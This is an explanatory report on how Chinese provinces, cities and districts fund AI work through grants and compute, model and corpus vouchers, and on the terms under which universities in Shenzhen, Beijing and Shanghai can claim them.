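# Provincial and municipal AI funding and compute vouchers for Chinese universities

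## What are local AI subsidies and compute vouchers in China?

Local AI subsidies in China are payments by provinces, cities and urban districts toward the cost of developing and using artificial intelligence. Some are ordinary research grants, and some go to research institutes that a city has founded. A newer kind, the compute voucher (算力券), covers part of the cost of renting AI chips in a data centre, and the money usually arrives after the computing is done. Local governments designed most of these schemes for companies, but many also admit universities, on terms that vary considerably between cities.

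### Who pays for what

The central government's role in vouchers has mostly been to encourage them. In December 2023, five central bodies, including the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), released a plan for a nationwide computing network, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). The commission's guidance for that programme included compute vouchers, which local governments issue, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. Ministries also support computing research directly. In 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology listed 22 data-centre technologies it wanted and invited companies and research institutes to apply for subsidies to develop them, according to the *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025),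 translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

More than one level of local government can subsidize the same computing bill. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济信息化委) set out such an arrangement in *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), its measures for wider use of AI. The city pays up to 30 percent of the rent on AI computing. The city and district together may pay up to 100 percent for at most a year, with a preference for young and small ventures. The commission also recommends applicants for a national voucher. Some districts offer subsidies on their own. Yuzhong, in Chongqing, subsidizes computing for companies, universities and research institutions under *渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）* (重庆市渝中区人民政府办公室, 2025), the district's policy on the "computing economy".

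Three kinds of local department matter to a university:

- The **economy and informatization bureau** runs industrial policy. It pays for things that help local firms make or use AI, and in many cities that includes the compute voucher.
- The **science and technology bureau** pays for research projects. In Shenzhen its programme for key industries gives up to 30 million yuan to a single project, and a university may lead one, under 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划项目申请指南*, the bureau's application guide.
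- The **education department** pays mainly for teaching. Many of the AI degree programmes at Chinese universities draw on joint funding from the Ministry of Education and the provinces, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute notes.

Research grants in the education channel can be very small. *中国高校产学研创新基金-星网锐捷数字教育创新专项申请指南* (2026) sets out the terms of a digital education fund that 教育部高等学校科学研究发展中心, a centre under the Ministry of Education, runs with two companies. Ordinary projects receive 50,000 to 200,000 yuan in cash, with the rest of the award in hardware and software. Up to 15 larger projects receive 200,000 to 500,000 yuan in cash. The funder and the university share any resulting intellectual property.

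Cities differ in how they divide this work among departments. Shenzhen's science and technology bureau, not its industry bureau, runs the city's compute voucher, which it calls a training voucher (训力券). A draft policy from Guangzhou's industry and informatization bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), *广州市推进算力基础设施高质量发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, would put the development and reform, industry and informatization, and science and technology departments jointly in charge of vouchers. Newer data bureaus have also taken on some of this work. A laboratory seeking funding therefore has to find out which office runs its city's scheme before it can find the right application guide.

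### What a compute voucher is, and what it is not

The vouchers mostly cover what Chinese policy calls intelligent compute (智能算力), meaning computing capacity built for AI. *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), from the state research academy 中国信息通信研究院, treats it as one of three main types of compute, alongside general computing and supercomputing.

Jiangxi, an inland province, opened its first province-level compute voucher scheme in August 2026. 江西省发展改革委's *8月31日截止！江西2026年算力券（数据券）兑现启动* (2026), a guide from the province's planning and industry departments, explains how it works. A company, research institute or university rents computing and pays for it, then uploads the contract, proof of payment, proof of use and a signed undertaking to a provincial website. The province refunds up to 20 percent of the spending, with a limit of 1 million yuan per applicant per year. Exchanging a voucher for this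 refund is called redemption (兑现).

A university that spends 2 million yuan renting AI computing in Jiangxi can get back at most 20%, or 400,000 yuan. It would have to spend at least 5 million yuan to reach the refund limit of 1 million. The province pays only once the year's refund reaches 10,000 yuan, which requires at least 50,000 yuan of rent. The refund covers computing and technical help in adapting work to the chips, but not separately sold bandwidth, security protection or databases. All these rates are maximums, and the first round had 30 million yuan in total, payable until it ran out. Twenty applicants receiving the highest combined limit of 1.5 million yuan, which includes the data purchases and model use described below, would have used it up.

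To get a research grant, an applicant proposes a project within a list of topics, and the funder chooses among the proposals. The funder can pay in advance, as Shenzhen's programme for key industries does, so a grant can get an experiment started. With a voucher that pays after use, the university can start only if it has cash to cover the bill in the meantime.

Local governments often announce compute vouchers together with two similar subsidies. A model voucher (模型券) helps pay for access to an existing AI model. Some places call it a token voucher because model providers charge by the token, a small unit of text. A corpus voucher (语料券) helps pay for training data. Shanghai's 2025 measures include all three vouchers.

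| Shanghai voucher | Announced total | Share of cost paid | Limit per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 600 million yuan | up to 30% from the city; up to 100% with the district, for at most one year | none stated |
| Model | 300 million yuan | up to 50% of the approved contract | 5 million yuan |
| Corpus | 100 million yuan | up to 30% of the approved contract | 5 million yuan |

Eligibility differs by voucher. Shenzhen opens its training voucher to universities, but *2026年深圳市人工智能语料券专项资金申报指南*, issued by the city's data bureau (深圳市政务服务和数据管理局), limits the corpus voucher to companies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute writes that companies can use model vouchers only for models registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. If the same holds for universities, a research group comparing Chinese models with unregistered foreign ones would have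 to pay for the foreign models itself.

Free campus computing is separate from local government compute vouchers, although the names can be similar. Tsinghua University and partner companies run "Tsinghua exclusive compute vouchers 2.0", which will give staff and students computing worth 30 million yuan over three years. *北京多所高校提供免费“算力福利”，加速AI创新应用*, a Xinhua report by 魏 (2026), describes this programme along with free coding agents at Peking University and free accounts for about 10,000 new students at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The universities and their partners distribute these allowances on campus, and nobody has to apply to the city.

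### Who counts as an applicant

Most schemes accept applications only from legal persons (法人), bodies that can sign contracts and apply for funds in their own name. The Shenzhen science and technology innovation bureau's (深圳市科技创新局) checklist for its training voucher, *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*, limits applicants to companies, universities and research institutions with independent legal person status. A university laboratory normally lacks that status, so a professor who needs chips has to apply through the university.

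In Jiangxi, an applicant may combine several projects in one claim, but the limit of 1 million yuan applies to the applicant as a whole. If ten laboratories at one university rent computing in the same year, they share a single limit, and the university's administration has to decide how to split it.

A second kind of applicant is the new-type R&D institution (新型研发机构), a research body outside the ordinary university and academy system, often founded with city money. The science ministry defined the category in 2019 in a document CSET translated as *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*. These institutions are independent legal entities with varied investors, market-style management and flexible hiring. The ministry allows them to register as public institutions, which CSET's note describes as organizations that government departments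 create and lead, including most universities. CSET's introduction is therefore too simple in calling new-type institutions "not state-run".

A professor who works at both a university and such an institute may have two routes to support. Shanghai offers AI institutes of this type, headed by leading scientists, up to 500 million yuan over three to five years, which is a hundred times the most that one recipient can get from the city's model voucher. The institute holds this money, not the university.

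### How vouchers spread

Chengdu's voucher scheme was probably the first run by a Chinese city. OpenGov Asia's *Revolutionising AI and High Performance Computing* (August 2023) reported vouchers worth up to 10 million yuan a year for use at the city's two large computing centres, and called the programme the first of its type in China. Universities were among the beneficiaries from the start. A computing centre in Nanjing ran a more modest scheme the same year, giving out trial vouchers for 24 to 96 hours of computing, at least 2,400 hours a week in all, according to the newspaper 现代快报 (Modern Express).

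Foreign readers mostly learned of vouchers from a Financial Times report in early 2024. According to Silicon UK's summary of the report, *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*, at least 17 city governments had by then pledged vouchers to start-ups, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. Chips were scarce because US export controls limited purchases from Nvidia and large Chinese cloud companies were keeping much of their stock for themselves. The summary mentions only start-ups, which is one reason the place of universities in these schemes is easy to miss. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* dates the introduction of the voucher plan to a central policy of December 2024. That is more than a year too late, since the same article mentions Chengdu's 2023 programme.

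Budgets then grew. Hangzhou's measures for the AI industry, 杭州市人民政府办公厅's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), raised the city's yearly total to 250 million yuan in July 2024, and Shanghai's 600 million followed a year later. By 2026 inland governments had started or expanded programs. In June, Wuhan announced a new round of 100 million yuan for universities, companies and solo founders, according to 钛媒体's *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券”*. The surrounding province, Hubei, decided to raise its subsidy rate and cover models and tokens, according to 证券时报's *湖北：发放“算力券”，提升补贴比例，将模型、词元等服务模式纳入补贴范围*. Jiangxi opened a second round in November, and 邵's newspaper report *最高150万元！江西第二批算力券开始兑现* (2026) shows that applicants could claim for computing as far back as January.

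The spread of compute vouchers has not always favoured universities. Rules revised in June 2026 added a "compute innovation voucher" to an older Beijing scheme, and the city's science and technology commission began issuing it in September. 北京青年报's *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (2026) lists small technology firms and start-up teams as the claimants. Universities are among the institutions that charge those firms to use their equipment.

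### The reasons governments give

Nearly every document puts reducing costs first. Shanghai's measures aim to lower the cost of innovation and of starting a business, and to build a world-class cluster of AI companies. Guangzhou's draft aims to reduce what companies pay for computing, models and data. Jiangxi wants to make research and digital upgrading cheaper to benefit the province's own AI industry. A Shanghai plan of August 2026 lists vouchers among its measures to promote private investment, as 第一财经's *上海：依法依规开展算力补贴，推广发放“算力券”“模型券”“语料券”* (2026) reported. The plan also encourages universities to use computing facilities that private firms have built, so university spending supports local business.

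Some governments also want to find users for data centres that they or their companies have already built, and Yuzhong's policy describes its subsidy as a way to "absorb" computing resources. Few if any voucher schemes state scientific discovery for its own sake as an aim. Shenzhen's comes closest, with a voucher meant to promote innovation in science and technology, probably because a science and technology bureau runs it.

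### What 安全 means in a funding call

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking researchers usually distinguish the two, so searching Chinese funding documents for 安全 returns many results unrelated to what they call AI safety.

The word 安全 ("safety" or "security") often refers to the computing equipment. Guangzhou's draft excludes storage, networking and 安全 services from its voucher, and 安全 there means the protection a data centre sells to its customers. In the industry ministry's 2025 campaign, the 安全 heading covers monitoring and maintenance robots that keep data centres running. Chongqing's plan for a computing hub (重庆市人民政府办公厅, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, 2026) calls for computing services that are "green and 安全".

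Applied to AI models, the word 安全 is still ambiguous. It can mean content safety, which in practice means filtering text and images that the authorities prohibit. It can also mean cybersecurity, such as protecting a model from theft or its users' data from leaks. Or it can mean what researchers call alignment and reliability, which is whether a system does what people intend, even in situations its developers did not foresee. Shanghai offers up to 20 million yuan for service platforms in several fields, including 安全 governance in frontier areas of AI. A laboratory that tests models for deception could fit that description, and so could a company that sells content filters. Only the list of funded projects would show which the city meant to support.

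An academic AI safety group is a university team whose main work is making AI systems reliable, controllable or aligned with human intent, or testing whether they are. Whether a team qualifies depends on what it studies, not on its name. A team that investigates why a model's trained refusals break down under pressure qualifies, even if its grant describes the work only as "trustworthy AI", but laboratories that build filters for banned content or protect networks from intruders do not.

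Computing costs differ greatly between such groups. One group might study whether training a large model to be honest in one setting also makes it honest in others. It has to train the model itself several times, with different data and comparison runs. If each run uses 64 chips for five days, ten runs take 3,200 card-days (one card-day is one chip used for one day). Another group might study whether a small, freely downloadable model represents true and false statements differently inside its network. It can record the model's internal activity and fit a simple classifier to that data on a single chip in a day or two. Whether the first group runs its experiment may depend on a refund of 20 or 50 percent. The second group would probably not spend enough to reach the minimum for a claim.

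## How does a compute voucher pay for a university's computing in Shenzhen?

In Shenzhen, a compute voucher works as a discount on the bill for renting AI chips. The university pays at least half of the bill, and the city later pays the rest to the company that supplied the chips, up to a yearly limit. The city calls it a training voucher, and it covers very little besides the training of AI models.

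### From contract to redemption

A university can use a voucher only with a computing provider that the city has approved. The city's science and technology innovation bureau, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025), published the conditions for approval in October 2025. A provider needs a national telecoms licence and a platform that logs the use of its chips. It also needs at least 300 petaflops of AI computing at 16-bit precision, where one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Nvidia rates its A100, a chip from 2020, at 312 trillion calculations per second at that precision, so about 960 of them would meet the threshold. Companies based elsewhere can qualify through a branch in Shenzhen, and the bureau sets no limit on the number of providers.

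A university with its own large cluster could in principle become a provider, since the conditions allow for public institutions that charge fees. It could then no longer claim vouchers, because the bureau does not let one organization do both.

The provider and the university must also be independent of each other, with no ties through investment, ownership, subordination or joint construction. In its October 2025 redemption guide, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025) banned only ties that affect fair market dealing, but it left out that qualification in the March 2026 guide. Under the 2025 wording, a university that had helped to build a computing centre could have argued that the tie was allowed because the centre charged it the same price as everyone else, but that argument probably fails under the 2026 wording.

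Once the university has chosen a provider, it signs a contract and only then applies for the voucher, so it commits to the price before it knows whether the city will share the cost. The contract must state the price and describe the training or inference (running a trained model) that the university will do. In its 2026 checklist, 深圳市科技创新局 accepts contracts signed on or after 9 December 2024 with the first group of approved providers, 7 April 2025 with the second, and 14 November 2025 with the third.

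The October 2025 application guide from 深圳市科技创新局 (2025) has the fullest terms for applicants. That round was open for a month. The university applies online, normally through the project leader's account. It attaches its approved annual accounts, a stamped description of how it will use the computing, and its consent to an audit. The university's legal representative must sign several of the documents. The bureau also requires degree certificates or professional titles for the project leader and two other main members, and proof that all three work full-time in Shenzhen. It rejects applications filed by agents.

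The bureau checks the application documents, commissions a further check, and publishes a list of proposed recipients for objections. Its time limit for this process is 60 working days, excluding some special steps. The bureau called the commissioned check an evaluation (评审) in the 2024 round and now calls it a verification (核查). The change suggests that reviewers check whether an application meets the conditions rather than rank the research. If so, an unfashionable project has a better chance of getting a voucher than a competitive grant, as long as the year's money lasts.

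The approval document is the voucher. The university holds it during the computing work, and it stays valid as long as the contract does. When the work is finished, the provider applies to redeem the voucher by confirming the transaction on the city's website and submitting the final invoice, bank records of the university's own payment, records of the computing, and evidence of what the training has produced so far.

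The university has to help with that evidence, which may worry a research group with unpublished work. In 2024 the bureau told claimants to have material ready on their training datasets and algorithms. By October 2025 it asked only for basic facts about the training and its intended use, although the provider still has to show some results.

### Who receives the money

The bureau pays the voucher money to the provider, because the provider files the claim. The March 2026 redemption guide describes the payment as support for the voucher holder, which is true in that the holder gets a lower bill.

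A Shenzhen voucher offsets part of the price, whereas in Jiangxi the university pays the whole bill and then asks the province for a refund. The Shenzhen bureau asks for bank records of what the university paid from its own funds. On a contract of 1.2 million yuan with a full voucher, the university would transfer 600,000 yuan and the provider would wait for the city to pay the other 600,000. A Shenzhen laboratory may therefore need only half as much cash to start as it would under a pure refund. However, the bureau's guides don't prohibit a provider from asking for the full price at the start and returning half once the city has paid, and a provider that is short of cash has good reason to ask.

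The money can take months to arrive because the bureau pays in rounds. The October 2025 round covered only computing that providers had completed by 30 September. A provider that finished a contract in early October missed that round but could apply in the one that opened on 13 March 2026 and closed a month later. The bureau then had its 60 working days, so the money could have arrived as late as July, about nine months after the computing finished.

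Each contract allows only one redemption. A provider with a two-year contract would therefore get nothing from the city until the contract ended, so a university might get better terms from its provider by signing several shorter contracts.

The final payment may also be smaller than the voucher. The bureau pays no more than half the actual cost of the computing, the voucher's face value, or the amount it approves after checking the claim, whichever is lowest. Its guides do not specify who covers the shortfall if it approves less than the university and the provider expected, so the two need to agree on this in their contract.

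### The rate, the cap and the minimum

The voucher covers up to 50 percent of a university's contract price. The bureau reserves the 60 percent rate for companies less than a year old, but press reports often give the higher figure. In February 2025 Lin Yi, the head of the city's AI industry office, announced vouchers of up to 60 percent and up to 10 million yuan. 环球网's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券”* (2025) and Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025) reported both figures and described the money as being for businesses, although universities can also claim it.

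In the application guide for 2024, 深圳市科技创新局 (2024) capped vouchers at 3 million yuan per claimant per year, or 2 million for larger companies. It required a minimum spend only from new companies that wanted the 60 percent rate. In 2025 the bureau raised the cap to 10 million yuan for everyone and began requiring each claimant to rent at least 500,000 yuan of qualifying computing a year.

The change helped large users but hurt small ones. A large company's cap rose fivefold, while a university with a 400,000 yuan bill could have saved 200,000 yuan in 2024 but nothing in 2025.

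For 2026, the March redemption guide keeps the 50 percent rate and the 10 million cap. The 2026 checklist does not mention the 500,000 yuan minimum, but it is a list for checking paperwork, so the omission is weak evidence that the bureau has dropped the rule.

The scheme's total funding is also limited. The city's AI policy of December 2024 provides up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). *Shenzhen to Provide Financial Support for City's AI Sector* (Qin) gives the same sum but describes it as help for local firms, another press account that omits universities. If all of the money went to vouchers, fifty claimants at the 10 million yuan cap would use it up. The bureau warns applicants that the number of awards depends on the city's research budget for the year, so a university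 that meets every condition may still get nothing.

### Three rentals

The table shows the most a university could save in a year under the 2024 rules and under the October 2025 rules, assuming all its computing qualifies and it receives no other subsidy.

| University's rental in one year | Largest saving, 2024 rules | Largest saving, 2025 rules | Share of the bill, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
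| 400,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan | nothing | 0% |
| 1.2 million yuan | 600,000 yuan | 600,000 yuan | 50% |
| 30 million yuan | 3 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 33% |

The laboratory with the 400,000 yuan bill may still be able to claim by combining its contract with another laboratory's. The bureau applies the minimum to what the claimant, here the university, rents in a year, and it asks a claimant with several contracts to file them together. If a second laboratory at the same university rents another 100,000 yuan of qualifying computing, the university reaches the 500,000 yuan minimum and can claim up to 250,000 yuan, of which the first laboratory's share would be 200,000. This is the natural reading of the October 2025 guide, although the bureau does not discuss laboratories. The laboratories would have to agree on one project leader for the application, and an administrator would have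 to know about both contracts in time.

The saving depends on how much computing the university ends up using. If the bureau grants a 600,000 yuan voucher for the 1.2 million yuan rental and the final bill is only 1 million, the city pays at most 500,000. If the bill comes to 1.5 million, the city still pays at most 600,000, the voucher's full value, and the university pays the extra 300,000 itself. A group that is unsure how many training runs it will need therefore has a reason to estimate high, though an unused voucher has a drawback, described below.

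How much computing this buys depends on the price of a card-day, which varies with the chip and the date. At 200 yuan per card-day, a round figure used for illustration and not a market quotation, 1.2 million yuan buys 6,000 card-days. Without the voucher, the university's own 600,000 yuan would have bought 3,000. The ten training runs described earlier, which need 3,200 card-days, would cost 640,000 yuan, of which the university would pay 320,000.

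Because the minimum is fixed in yuan, it excludes more research as computing gets cheaper. If a card-day costs less than about 156 yuan, the experiment's 3,200 card-days cost less than the 500,000 yuan minimum, and the university can't qualify on this experiment alone. At 150 yuan, the experiment costs 480,000 yuan and earns no subsidy, so the university pays more than it would have paid at 200 yuan with a voucher.

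Half the bill for a university with 30 million yuan of contracts would be 15 million, but the city pays at most 10 million, which is one third of the bill. The subsidy reaches this cap at 20 million yuan of contracts, so the university gets nothing for any rental above that. Suppose ten laboratories spend 3 million each. If the university divides the subsidy equally, each laboratory gets 1 million instead of the 1.5 million it could have had alone. If the university distributes it in order of application, the first six laboratories get 1.5 million each, the seventh gets 1 million, and the last three get nothing.

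Unredeemed vouchers from the previous year further reduce the amount a university can apply for. If providers have not redeemed 4 million yuan of a university's vouchers from last year, the bureau counts them towards this year's 10 million yuan cap, and the university can apply for only 6 million more. A laboratory can therefore lose its subsidy because another laboratory overestimated its needs or a provider filed its paperwork late.

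### Paying the other half from a grant

University laboratories often pay for computing out of government research grants, and the rules on combining these grants with vouchers are hard to interpret. Under the October 2025 guide, the bureau refuses a voucher if the same project has already received other public money for renting the computing and the total exceeds 50 percent of the contract. Read literally, this total does not include the voucher, so a laboratory with a 1.2 million yuan contract could take 600,000 yuan from a grant and 600,000 from the voucher, and its university would pay nothing. With 700,000 yuan from the grant, the laboratory would get no voucher.

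The provider later has to submit bank records showing that the university paid its share from self-raised funds (自筹资金). The bureau does not define this term in its voucher guides. A finance office might reasonably include any money the university already holds, including government grants, but an auditor might just as reasonably object that grants are public money. The 2026 checklist refers to other public funding for "intelligent computing services". Read narrowly, that phrase would cover a second compute subsidy but not a general research grant.

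Whether grant money counts as self-raised matters most to laboratories with no income from industry. A laboratory with a key-industry grant from 深圳市科技创新局 may well want to spend part of it on renting chips. If the grant does not count, the laboratory has to find its half of the rent elsewhere or do without the voucher. A university would be wise to get the bureau's answer in writing before it signs a contract.

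### What the university may use the chips for

The bureau's guides list three kinds of training that a voucher can support. Pre-training builds a model from a large body of data. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts an existing model with examples of the answers it should give. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by scoring what it produces. A university laboratory that downloads a free model and fine-tunes it, rather than building its own, is therefore doing work that the voucher covers.

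The voucher covers inference only when its purpose is to check the results of training. For example, a group that fine-tunes a model on hospital records can use the voucher to test each saved version on a set of diagnoses. The voucher does not cover a study that only measures how often someone else's finished model gets the same diagnoses wrong, however many chips it uses. Many academic studies of AI models test finished models in this way.

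The guides also refer throughout to large models (大模型) but do not specify a size. A model with several billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) would presumably qualify. A laboratory that trains hundreds of very small networks to study how learning works can be less sure of qualifying.

A contract to run a finished model might pass the first review but fail at redemption, after the university has used the computing. According to the 2026 checklist, the contract should describe the "training and application" of a large model. The word "application" appeared in the 2024 rules, when the voucher covered much more. In the redemption guide of March 2026, however, the bureau limits payment to training and validation and refuses to pay for a voucher used for anything else.

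In 2024 a university could also spend the voucher on access to existing models. Under that year's guide, the voucher covered up to half the cost of models that a claimant ran on its own machines, used in the cloud or reached through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another), if the purpose was to develop or promote an application. By October 2025 the bureau had removed this use from the training voucher.

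The city's industry bureau now also subsidizes access to AI models with a separate model voucher, which only companies can use. The bureau revised the terms in April 2026 in *打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程* (深圳市工业和信息化局, 2026). The voucher covers up to 30 percent of what a company spends on model subscriptions, API fees and tools for building AI agents. A company can normally get up to 1 million yuan a year, and never more than 2 million. It has to spend at least 500,000 yuan, half the previous minimum, on models registered with the national internet regulator. With this voucher, the company buying the services applies for redemption and receives the cash itself, in principle every quarter.

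The exclusion of universities looks deliberate. The industry bureau names universities as eligible for another programme in the same document, which matches national funding for certain AI projects. But it requires applicants for the model voucher to be companies that do business in Shenzhen, so a professor could claim one through a start-up but not through a university laboratory. For a university that develops applications with other people's models, the city's contribution has fallen from up to 50 percent to zero.

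### When the scheme runs out

Shenzhen Daily reported that the December 2024 policy took effect on the 18th, the day the city announced it, and would last two years, so it expires on about 18 December 2026. The approvals that the science bureau gave providers in its October 2025 round end on 31 December 2026. Universities have until the same date to sign a contract and complete the computing.

It is unclear whether the city will renew the policy. Neither the redemption guide of March 2026 nor the industry bureau's revised rules of April mentions a successor. The bureau's rules run until 30 June 2027, six months after the policy they carry out ends. The bureau may expect a renewal, or it may only want time to pay the remaining claims. The second explanation fits the model voucher better, since that voucher covers only services that took place by 31 August 2026.

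The training voucher could probably continue if the policy lapsed and the city kept providing the money, because the policy is not its only basis. The science bureau opened the 2024 application round in November 2024, a month before the city announced the policy, and based it on older rules for innovation vouchers. In later guides, the bureau cites four documents as the basis for the scheme, including the December 2024 policy and the bureau's own 2025 implementation plan.

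The bureau requires the claimant to complete the contracted computing by 31 December 2026, and each contract can be redeemed only once. Until the bureau sets new dates, a university whose contract runs into February 2027 could lose the subsidy for the whole contract, including the months before the deadline. A university that finishes on time still needs the bureau to open another redemption round in 2027, because the March 2026 round covered only computing completed by 12 April.

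## Can universities claim compute vouchers in Beijing and Shanghai?

An ordinary university cannot claim Beijing's main compute voucher, because the city limits it to certain kinds of company and to new-type R&D institutions. A separate scheme in one of the city's development zones might be open to a university that works there. Shanghai's rules seem to let universities apply, but the forms are written for companies, and no university appears to have announced receiving a voucher.

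### Beijing's voucher since 2024

Beijing's economy and informatization bureau (北京市经济和信息化局) runs the city's compute voucher, which is separate from the science and technology commission's compute innovation voucher. The bureau pays after the applicant has used the computing.

The bureau's 2024 guide, *算力券补贴政策申报说明*, limited claims to software and manufacturing companies. They could use the computing for scientific research, among other fields, so a company building a model for chemists could claim, but a university's chemistry department could not.

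The next year's guide, *算力券补贴申报说明* (2025), added technology service companies and new-type R&D institutions to the list of eligible applicants. It also set minimum computing spending that few research groups could reach. Applicants training a large model or running a platform that supplies models to other firms had to spend at least 80 million yuan. For general-purpose agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence), the minimum was 20 million yuan, and the agent needed more than 50,000 daily users.

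The bureau split the scheme into four tracks in *算力券政策申报说明* (2026), and a company may apply on only one of them.

| Year and track | Who or what qualifies | Largest share of the bill | Cap | Minimum bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | software and manufacturing companies | 20% | 2 million yuan a year | none stated |
| 2025 | the same, plus technology service companies and new-type R&D institutions | 20% | 30 million yuan | 80 million yuan, or 20 million for agents |
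| 2026, track one | new-type R&D institutions working on AI | 50% | 30 million yuan | none stated |
| 2026, track two | projects on a national list of industrial AI tasks, or in line with city plans | 20% | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan |
| 2026, track three | open-source projects | 20% | 1 million yuan | none stated |
| 2026, track four | models and agents registered since 1 January 2026 | 10% | 300,000 yuan | none stated |

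The 2026 rules are much more generous to research institutes. A new-type R&D institution that spent 60 million yuan training a large model would have received nothing under the 2025 rules, which required at least 80 million. It could now get back half, or 30 million yuan, if its project fits the bureau's chosen topics, such as agents or AI for science.

Companies with large bills can get less in 2026. One that spent 100 million yuan on training could get 20 million in 2025 but at most 5 million on track two in 2026. The smallest contract that track two accepts already qualifies for up to 4 million, so every project's maximum there is between 4 and 5 million yuan.

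The 2026 round covers only computing that providers delivered between 8 September 2025 and 31 March 2026. Total support for one contract from national, city and district governments may not exceed 50 percent of the approved computing cost. An institute that receives the full 50 percent from the city therefore cannot also receive a district subsidy. A software company with a 20 percent voucher could still receive another 30 percent from its district.

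### Can a university get in indirectly?

A public university is neither a company nor a new-type R&D institution, and none of the three guides lists universities as applicants. Other places name universities when they mean to include them, as Jiangxi does in its rules, *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法*, so a Beijing university would find it hard to argue that its omission was an oversight.

A professor who also works at a new-type R&D institution has the best chance of benefiting. The institution would apply in its own name, for its own project and computing contract. The bureau requires the institution and its computing provider to be fully independent, with no shared directors or senior managers, shareholdings, profit-sharing agreements or administrative ties between them. An institution could not, for example, claim for computing rented from the university that supervises it.

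A professor's start-up could apply as a technology service company. If it released a newly registered model and spent 3 million yuan on computing, it could get 300,000 yuan under track four. The money would belong to the company, and its project would have to use the computing.

The open-source track is the closest fit for the many university laboratories that already publish their models and code for free. Instead of applying, the developer publishes its project on a platform the bureau has chosen, such as Alibaba Cloud or the model-sharing site ModelScope (魔搭社区). The city's digital economy promotion centre (北京市数字经济促进中心) reviews the projects and picks the winners. The platform then sends the bureau the computing records and contracts, and the developer receives the money.

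A university laboratory probably cannot get money this way. The bureau's term for the developer, 开发主体, is broad enough to include a university, but the bureau calls the centre's list of winners a list of companies, and the general limit on who may apply seems to cover all four tracks. Even if a laboratory were eligible, it would get back at most 200,000 yuan on a bill of 1 million.

A research group would also have trouble with the paperwork. The bureau requires proof that the applicant has filed or registered a model with the authorities, which developers normally do before offering it to the public. Many academic models never reach that stage. The project report must also cover three years of revenue from the applicant's main business and compare its product with competitors' products. Even a new-type R&D institution, which the bureau clearly means to support, may find parts of the paperwork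 hard to complete.

### The development zone that admits public institutions

The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial zone in the southeast of the city, has its own voucher scheme. Its information technology bureau set out the latest terms in *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). The zone refunds up to 30 percent of AI computing costs, capped at 20 million yuan per applicant per year. The scheme's yearly budget is 100 million yuan, so five applicants at the limit would use it up.

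The zone accepts applications from companies, public institutions (事业单位) and social organizations that operate within the 225 square kilometres of Yizhuang New Town. Most Chinese universities are public institutions. The bureau used the same wording in its guide for the previous half-year, *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南*, so the inclusion of public institutions is unlikely to be a mistake.

For example, a university might have its main campus elsewhere in Beijing and a robotics laboratory inside the zone. If the laboratory rents AI chips for 2 million yuan in the first half of 2026 and the university qualifies, the university can get back up to 600,000 yuan.

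The location rule probably doesn't exclude universities. The zone requires applicants to operate and have fixed premises there, but not to be registered there. Tsinghua and Peking University have their main campuses in Haidian, on the other side of the city, so they would need to set up operations in the zone if they have none there. It is less clear whether a university with one laboratory in the zone could claim for computing used by its laboratories elsewhere. A university with a full campus there would have a stronger case.

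The laboratory trains small networks to control a robot arm, and this work could also qualify under the zone's new wording. For the second half of 2025, the zone required applicants to train or apply large AI models for particular industries, but for the first half of 2026 it requires only the "training and application" of models. The zone now counts only the part of the rent that pays for the chips, so the laboratory would need an invoice that lists chip rental separately from other services.

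The required documents are a bigger obstacle. The zone requires a business licence, special value-added tax invoices and audited accounts for the past two years. A public university has a certificate of registration as a public institution, not a business licence. The stated purpose of the policy behind the scheme is also to help companies buy computing.

Even so, the business licence requirement can hardly apply to everyone. Social organizations don't have business licences either, so enforcing it would exclude two of the three kinds of applicant the zone invites. Officials presumably accept another certificate, but the guide doesn't mention one, so a university should ask before counting on the money.

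An eligible university would still have to pass an expert review and an audit by an outside firm. The zone then publishes the names of successful applicants before it pays them. A university's name on one of those lists would confirm that universities are eligible.

Small laboratories would do better here than in Shenzhen. The zone pays any refund of at least 10,000 yuan, so at the full 30 percent rate a bill of about 33,400 yuan is enough. The laboratory with the 400,000 yuan bill, which gets nothing on its own under Shenzhen's 2025 rules, could get 120,000 yuan. It would have to apply quickly, because the zone accepted claims for the first half of 2026 only from 31 August to 20 September.

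### What Shanghai pays

Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for compute vouchers in its July 2025 measures. That would support 2 billion yuan of computing if every recipient got the city's full 30 percent subsidy.

A university should probably plan on vouchers covering at most 30 percent of the cost. The clearest offers of full funding, which combine city and district money, are for companies in particular places. In its "AI towns", low-cost clusters for AI firms, Shanghai offers innovative companies vouchers that cover up to 100 percent of the cost, with a limit of 1 million yuan per company for each voucher type. In January 2026 an official described these vouchers as support for start-ups in Shanghai's Pudong and Xuhui districts, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026).

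The city also supports companies in 模速空间, an incubator for large-model developers. The incubator's operator writes a letter for each applicant, confirming its tenancy, vouching for its prospects and recommending a subsidy rate. A university laboratory outside the incubator cannot get such a letter.

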